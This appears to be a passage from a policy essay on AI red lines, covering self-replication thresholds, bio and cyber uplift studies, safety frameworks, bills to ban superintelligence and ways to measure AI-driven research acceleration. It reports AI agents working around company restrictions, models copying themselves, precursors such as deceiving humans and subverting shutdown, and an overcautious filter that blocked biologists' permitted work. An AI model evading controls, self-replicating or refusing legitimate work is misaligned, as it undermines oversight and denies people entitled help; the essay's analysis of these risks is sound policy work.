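Changes to the companies' own rules strengthen the criticism. Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues recount that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. The companies made these changes on their own, while the skill was improving quickly. The changes may still have been sensible, since a skill that a mediocre model showed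 in 2024 is a poor warning sign of catastrophe.

The campaign responds that voluntary limits fail in just this way, so governments need binding ones. Its supporters also argue that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can currently manage. On this view, if existing models break a rule, that is a reason to enforce it. This argument is persuasive for dangerous conduct but weak for the mere ability to self-replicate, because enforcing the rule against Llama 3.1 would be very burdensome and prevent very little harm.

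The essay more helpfully suggests defining the line by starting with behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that clearly isn't, then using test cases to shrink the grey area between them. An agent that starts a second server on its owner's orders is acceptable, and one that breaks into strangers' computers and installs itself there is not. The Fudan trials fall between the two, so they don't show that every sensible version of the line has been crossed.

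Participants at the London meeting also discussed restricting what models can access rather than what they can do. Developers would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial or cloud services, and cloud companies would keep logs of large AI workloads. An inspector can check permissions and logs without measuring any trait. The participants pointed out that a capable model might find a way around the controls or persuade a person to help it. Cloud logs would also miss any copy that can run outside a data centre, such as on a household appliance.

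## Thresholds for help with biological and cyber weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer delay a release because a model can copy itself, but both take extra precautions with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers can confirm self-replication by checking whether a second copy is running. To assess the weapons risk, they have to compare how well people do with the model and with the tools they would otherwise have, because the companies define the danger as that difference, which they call uplift.

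### Help for whom?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a known kind of weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

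The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. It assumes a much stronger team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but none of the world's few hundred top specialists. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise", so the team doesn't need to recruit such a specialist.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar definitions into their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's "High" level covers help for novices who want to make known biological or chemical threats, while Google DeepMind's threshold covers help for people with low to medium resources.

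Specifying who gets the help makes sense, because an explanation that would greatly improve a student's chances may be useless to a virologist. But the amount of uplift also depends on what the person would have had otherwise. If a company compares each model only with the previous one, each may add too little to cross the threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold avoids this by using as its baseline a world in which the best AI dates from 2023, but its lower threshold specifies no such baseline.

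Anthropic can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but its policy calls for precautions, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. In September 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. Anthropic released the model to vetted customers as Mythos 5.1 and to the public as Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

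The select agent rules are similar in that they let a registered laboratory keep anthrax, but the government writes the list of agents and inspects the laboratories. Anthropic itself decides where its threshold is, whether a model has crossed it, and whether the precautions are good enough.

### What the law requires

Legislators in California and New York, and the European Commission, have given these private thresholds some legal force.

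| Law or code | What it requires of the largest developers | Does it ever forbid a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish their thresholds and the precautions attached to them, and follow both | Only where the company's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Only where the company's own framework does |
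| The EU's code of practice, for companies that sign it | Set risk tiers, test models against them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

SB 53 describes the outcomes it is meant to prevent, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but each company chooses the level of ability at which its precautions begin. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

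This gives companies a reason to stay vague. If a company promised to withhold any model that scored above 60% on a named test, a prosecutor could prove it had broken the promise. It would be much harder to prove a company had failed to act "as appropriate", a phrase that Stelling and colleagues found in several frameworks.

New York came closer to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act into line with California's and removed the prohibition. Even the original version was based on risk, so a company with strong enough safeguards could presumably have released a model with the dangerous ability.

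The EU code goes furthest, because companies that sign it promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. But the code calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating that risk without defining them, and researchers do not agree on which methods qualify (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

None of the three forbids the capability itself, and no other law appears to do so either. Schwab and colleagues found almost no prohibitions on AI capabilities related to biological weapons or offensive cyber operations in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, but that law regulates people's conduct rather than AI capabilities. The federal funding ban on dangerous pathogen research exempts most purely computational work.

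### Measuring uplift

Researchers who study productivity use "uplift" to mean any measurable gain in people's performance from AI. In safety research, the term usually refers to gains that could create or increase a danger, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Both groups face the problem that a capable model does not necessarily improve its user's performance.

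The easiest way to gather evidence is to give the model an exam. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That score measures what o3 knew, but not whether a beginner would think of the right questions or could follow the answers in a laboratory.

Researchers can also give the questions to novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They also did worse than the models did alone, which suggests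 that the novices' involvement lowered the models' accuracy.

Planning exercises are closer to the real worry. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned hypothetical attacks on paper. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others had only an ordinary search engine. One group first planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

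The researchers called uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and found the least uplift in biology. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The standard is strict, so a result below it is weak evidence that a model gives no help.

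The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus, with no human guidance apart from safety training and a session on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

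Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. AI may still have helped somewhat, since the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The estimated gain on a typical task in a pooled analysis was about 1.4 times, but the margin of error included no gain. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

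In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply, was only part of the explanation. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to get a planning step right, but only 12 went on to succeed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a workable plan. The success rate for the practical part might therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

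The 41% may be too high, since people who planned correctly may also have been better at hands-on work. But the models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Weaknesses in the AI may therefore partly explain the limit on what novices could do in 2025.

The newest trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), is much smaller. Novices planned on paper with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but warned that the sample was small and included a significant outlier.

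Comparing two AI models is a fair way to estimate how much danger one more release adds. But it can't show how much more help either model gives than a search engine, and if every company used this comparison, each could justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size using the models on sale in late 2026, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models. These studies also tested novices or people with limited training, so they have little bearing on Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns teams of trained scientists.

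### Acting before the evidence is in

Companies have acted before trials settled the matter. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with such weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent in July.

A laboratory trial takes too long to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues published their explanation in November 2026, when the models in the trial were long out of date. A weak result also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because more persistent users or better elicitation might bring it out.

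A missing filter could also do far more harm than an unnecessary one, since it might contribute to an epidemic rather than just annoy biologists and slow their work. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial probably rules out an effect that large for the models it used, but not for their successors.

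Companies have even less to guide them in applying the higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can apparently give a dangerous team significant help without functionally substituting for the expert it lacks. It's hard to see how an outsider could check whether a model can substitute for the expert or only help the team.

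An overcautious filter made Claude Fable 5 much less useful to biologists, whose requests mostly went to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That correction took about two months, whereas American officials took nearly five years to remove three bacteria from the select agent list. The longer delay is a good reason to hesitate before writing a suspected capability into a statute.

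### Can developers take the knowledge out?

Safeguards of this kind leave the ability in the model. For a developer that publishes its weights, keeping the dangerous material out of the training data would be a more reliable precaution. The best-known evidence that this can work comes from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which models trained on filtered data resisted later retraining. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

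Filtering the training data had a more modest effect in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. It reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third, without a noticeable loss in general knowledge or coding.

Results can depend on how finely the developer filters. Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also removes the harmless science around it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing individual words and parts of words, using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. This harmed other knowledge less for the same reduction in medical ability. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This gap grew with model size, which is encouraging, though even the largest models were tiny by commercial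 standards.

Removal seems less durable in models trained on genetic sequences. Wei and colleagues found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) that a little retraining could sometimes quickly restore knowledge that the developers had left out. A law that accepted filtering as proof of compliance would therefore have to require separate tests for each kind of model.

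O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, which a search tool might do automatically. The companies define the danger as the help a model gives beyond what the internet already provides. If the missing facts are online, much of a model's help to a novice may consist of explaining them and spotting mistakes, and a filter aimed at facts won't necessarily remove those skills.

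Still, removal suits biology relatively well, because most customers never ask about dangerous pathogens and a company could sell the full model to the few scientists who need it.

### The harder case of cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the customers who need the dangerous skill include nearly everyone who maintains software, since defenders search for the same flaws as attackers.

Anthropic's arrangements for Mythos 5.1 show how awkward it is to sell a skill widely to defenders while keeping it from attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic let only vetted people and organisations use the model directly. But any business on the company's Enterprise plan could use Claude Security, a product that finds flaws in software using the same model's capabilities. The publicly available Fable 5.1 could also search for flaws, although its safeguards still blocked some harmless security work.

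A tool that reports flaws and suggests repairs offers a little protection, because it is less convenient for an attacker than one that writes the attack. But it can't reliably distinguish attackers from defenders. Much of the world's important software is open source, so a criminal can submit the same code as the volunteers who maintain it.

By November Anthropic was relying more on checking its customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for the less restricted version. This resembles the select agent rules, which require laboratories to register, except that a company runs the process instead of the government. It probably favours large firms over the unpaid maintainer of a small but widely used program, who may have no organisation to apply through.

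Removing a model's ability to find software flaws would be worse for defenders than restricting access to it. Attackers could turn to another developer's model, while everyone who relied on the weakened model would find fewer flaws. Defenders can publish a software fix within days and protect millions of computers. Biologists can't protect people against a new virus that quickly, so the case for giving everyone dangerous skills is much weaker in biology.

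Cyber skill is easier to test than biological skill. Carlini and colleagues counted Mythos Preview's working attacks on Firefox without having to recruit novices or risk an outbreak. But once a model can carry out an attack by itself, uplift to a particular kind of person is no longer a natural measure. OpenAI's 2025 framework dealt with this by defining its "High" level for cybersecurity partly by what the model automates, such as finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Mythos Preview would very likely qualify, as would any model equally good at protecting a browser.

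Regulators could test whether a model violates a ban at that level, but the ban would outlaw some of the best defensive tools available. The companies' approach of combining safeguards with vetted access seems like the better policy for models that stay on their own servers. It is much less effective for open-weight models, because their developers can't check who downloads them.

### Why the thresholds stay in words

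Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies defined many thresholds with words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but gave no measurable conditions for them.

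The researchers graded documents, so a careful company with a short framework would have scored badly. They also graded the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. But they found that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that some of the vagueness was avoidable.

Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it hasn't fixed the tests in advance because AI is developing so fast that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will then be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as one. Ideally, it wants independent bodies to judge these arguments for the whole industry. It won't commit to taking all of its recommended precautions if other companies don't, because it fears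 that careful companies would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace of development.

Engineers can list most of the ways in which a nuclear plant might fail and estimate a probability for each, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in unforeseen ways. Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative for reasons like this.

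Flexible wording also lets a company change its thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another change, made since the previous report, to the threshold for novel weapons. The changes may well have been improvements, and the company keeps a public record of them. But if a company rewrites a threshold in the same year that its models come close to it, outsiders have to place a good deal of trust in the company.

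Gupta and colleagues show that numerical cut-offs can be set, at least for a single study, but their experience also shows the limits of such cut-offs. They settled some in discussion with specialists and expect to revise them as models improve. One cut-off was met if specialists rated at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level. The model met it in all four fields, including fields with no material uplift, so a statute using that figure would have treated very different risks as the same.

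Even though tests go out of date, a regulator could require each company to name its test, comparison group and cut-off before evaluating a new model. The company could change them for the next model, but not after seeing the current model's results. Specialists would still judge what counts as dangerous, and courts would have a definite rule to enforce. Anthropic's policy already comes closer to this for automated AI research, where one trigger is a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

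## Bills to ban self-improving AI and superintelligence

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress triggers extra precautions, but Anthropic chose that threshold and can change it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to put a similar limit into criminal law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, would outlaw AI systems with certain abilities, however their owners use them. It is closer to a pure trait ban than anything the EU, California or New York has passed.

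The sponsors worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. If each round went faster than the last, people might not have time to check one system before its successor arrived. The 2024 Beijing statement put unapproved self-improvement in the same red line as self-replication.

### What the act would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

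The sponsors unveiled the full bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes its definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and doesn't mention systems that only match it. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term generally used for AI at about the human level, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, a ban on AI that matches humans would have covered a product already on sale, while a ban on AI that exceeds them might not.

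Even "exceeds" is ambiguous, because a court would have to decide which humans to compare a model with and in how many subjects it must outperform them. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virology experts it was compared with in 2025, but few people considered it superintelligent.

The act would apply long before anyone built a superintelligence, because it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in Reason in November. They include:

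- being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The weapons, deception and self-modification items come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also mentions subverting shutdown commands as an ability the act would ban.

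It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The EU's Article 5, by contrast, lets a company build a banned system in its laboratory. Covering internal use makes sense here because a developer that automated its research would do so with models the public never sees.

The ban on possession is harder to defend. Any competent chatbot can deceive people when asked, so a student with an open-weight chatbot on her laptop arguably possesses a banned system. A court could avoid that result by ruling that a system displays this characteristic only if it deceives people without being asked, but that would turn the rule into a ban on a propensity. The weapons item has a similar problem, because studies of uplift so far disagree about how much models help.

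An individual who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under the select agent rules. The sponsors compare this sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

The act would also pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal may be feasible for knowledge of pathogens, which a developer can filter out of the training data. But skill at AI research draws on general ability in code and mathematics, so removing it would probably ruin the model for most other work.

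### Can today's models automate AI research?

The research characteristic reads quite differently depending on how much of the process a model has to automate, and on how fast "greatly" is.

| Reading | What a model would have to do | Do the leading models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automate part of the process | Write and run the code for an experiment without help | Yes |
| Automate the whole process | Build a better successor with no human contribution | No |
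| Greatly accelerate the process | Make a developer's progress much faster than it would be without AI | It depends on where "greatly" begins |

If the ban applied to any system that does part of the process, it would cover every good coding assistant. It might also cover much older programs that automatically try out training settings and keep the best ones.

A ban limited to models that can automate the whole process of AI development would cover no model now on the market. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the evaluation organisation METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But such a ban would take effect too late, because the developer would already have the system the law was meant to prevent.

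That leaves acceleration, which is the most sensible reading and the hardest to apply. Acceleration depends on the company as well as the model. A developer with many chips can run thousands of copies of a model on experiments, while a university with the same model can run only a few. The model's parameters are identical in both places, but only the developer's research speeds up much. A tester who examined only the parameters would therefore struggle to predict how much the model would accelerate research.

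### The sponsors and their critics

Sanders and Casar argue that developers are losing control of their systems. In their announcement, they cite a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions. They also quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay their work if it became too dangerous, and say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. The companies have often rewritten their thresholds, which supports his argument.

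A useful law also has to cover weaker precursors, because a superintelligence able to disempower humanity could presumably resist an inspector. Some employees of the companies support a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti).

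Schlangen objects that the act bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of every capability ban, including the rules on keeping smallpox, and it is a weak argument against banning something that could kill everyone. His criticism of the drafting is more persuasive. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. He writes that it is debatable whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would immediately outlaw the leading models.

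The sponsors might accept that, since they want to pause advanced development anyway, but they describe only the pause as temporary. If the precursor ban stayed in force afterwards, the new department could legally approve almost no advanced models, even after writing its safety rules. Casar also says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs, which is hard to reconcile with a list of banned precursors that includes deceiving humans.

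Schlangen also notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A researcher who trained a model knowing it might speed up AI research could therefore face prison, even if she hoped it wouldn't. Nearly everyone who trains a large model knows about that risk, because skills often emerge in training without anyone planning them, as Mythos Preview's hacking ability did.

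The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for AI regulation, opposes the bill for a different reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, possibly for several years, but he rejects a permanent ban imposed by the United States alone. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but American developers would have to stop whether or not anyone else did. Marcus wrote on the day of the announcement, before the text came out, and his objection does not depend on how the bill is drafted.

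The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Republicans control Congress, and in the week the sponsors unveiled the bill, President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

### Narrower bills

Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that targets what a model does. According to a summary described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that, without human involvement, change their basic goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

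A model that only helps engineers write code would probably be legal under Khanna's wording, because it isn't improving itself. This wording is narrower than the Sanders and Casar test, and an investigator could look for evidence of self-improvement in a company's records. It still has a gap, because if an AI proposes every change to its successor and an engineer merely clicks "approve", the company can say that a person made the improvements. Experts at the London meeting on red lines expected companies to make this kind of claim.

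Khanna's proposed penalties are better targeted too. According to Stan, they would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system. A court can decide whether somebody switched off a log without measuring what the system can do. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the agency, which would license both training and deployment. This licensing would resemble the approval that a registered laboratory needs for a restricted experiment on a select agent. In late September, Khanna was still preparing to introduce the bill, after consulting METR and other AI safety organisations.

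Casar has since moved in the same direction. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican support in the new Congress. Schlangen reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the act he had written with Sanders. A skinny bill that borrowed the act's wording would keep its hardest problem, because "automate or greatly accelerate" is the part that concerns self-improvement.

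A British bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that one supporter warned such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. A national ban would address the danger from a system in British data centres, but not from one abroad that could reach Britain over the internet. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could train such a system elsewhere. As of early December, there was no sign that Parliament had passed the bill.

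### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Any law based on acceleration needs an estimate of how fast a company would progress without AI. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

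METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
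| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures show how fast the models improved, but applying the law would also require knowing why. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls that estimate tentative and says other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

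If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, and the speed-up from AI would be about 1.6 times (1.9 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.1 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. Anthropic could therefore be well within a legal limit of two or just over it, depending on choices about which reasonable statisticians disagree.

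The results may also not apply to all of the work, because the index consists mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and much research is messier. METR acknowledged that it might be overstating the acceleration for this reason, or because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

Anthropic's own threshold has already led to this kind of dispute. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic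 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Using a number helps less than one might hope. It narrowed the argument to the difference between 1.97 and 2, but nobody can measure acceleration anywhere near that accurately. If a prison sentence depended on the measurement, both sides would hire statisticians to dispute it.

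Outsiders also have no way to check the estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable because a full account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. But a regulator would then need access to confidential data, including results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's recent internal models were added to the data, and that with public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed since a single jump at Mythos.

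Methods that take less work have produced weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

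Randomised trials have programmers do some tasks with AI and others without, so the results don't rely on people's impressions. These trials are getting harder to run because programmers who expect a lot of help from AI don't want to work without it. They decline to take part or withhold the tasks where AI would help most, so the trials underestimate its effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the underlying skills of public models are also becoming harder to measure.

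Google DeepMind has given different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if the situation changed in a few weeks, or if Kavukcuoglu used "self-improvement" more loosely than the October report did, but a company facing prosecution would prefer the October account.

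### Precise thresholds and the risk they stand for

Regulators could instead ban something easier to measure than acceleration. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an interview study from March 2026, suggests that a threshold tracks the risk less closely as it becomes more precise. Of the 25 researchers interviewed at leading AI companies and universities, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines for it.

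Suppose a law banned AI from writing more than half of a developer's code. An auditor could check that fairly easily, but Google DeepMind would have broken the law even though its October report found no significant speed-up. A rival could stay under the limit by having people type in the changes its AI suggested. A rule that "AI must not make research dangerously fast" would describe the risk much better, but auditors would each apply it differently.

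The interviews covered only 25 researchers and took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The researchers might be more willing to accept a crude red line now. Almost all of them favoured making companies more transparent, and a regulator would need that transparency to enforce any threshold based on acceleration.

### Banning an input instead

Some proposals limit training compute instead of measuring ability. Training compute is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. For a language model, this is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1, which copied itself in the Fudan experiment, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

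Several laws already use such thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, rather than to ban systems. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025 that would require developers to test advanced systems, also uses 10²⁶.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, propose a ban based on computing thresholds. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and the use of more than 10²³ operations to improve an existing model. Countries would have to register and monitor any group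 of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common in AI data centres. People could keep using current AI applications that were safe.

A rough calculation shows why so few chips matter. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Someone cheating with just under the registration limit would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Combining several unregistered groups of chips would be faster, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones.

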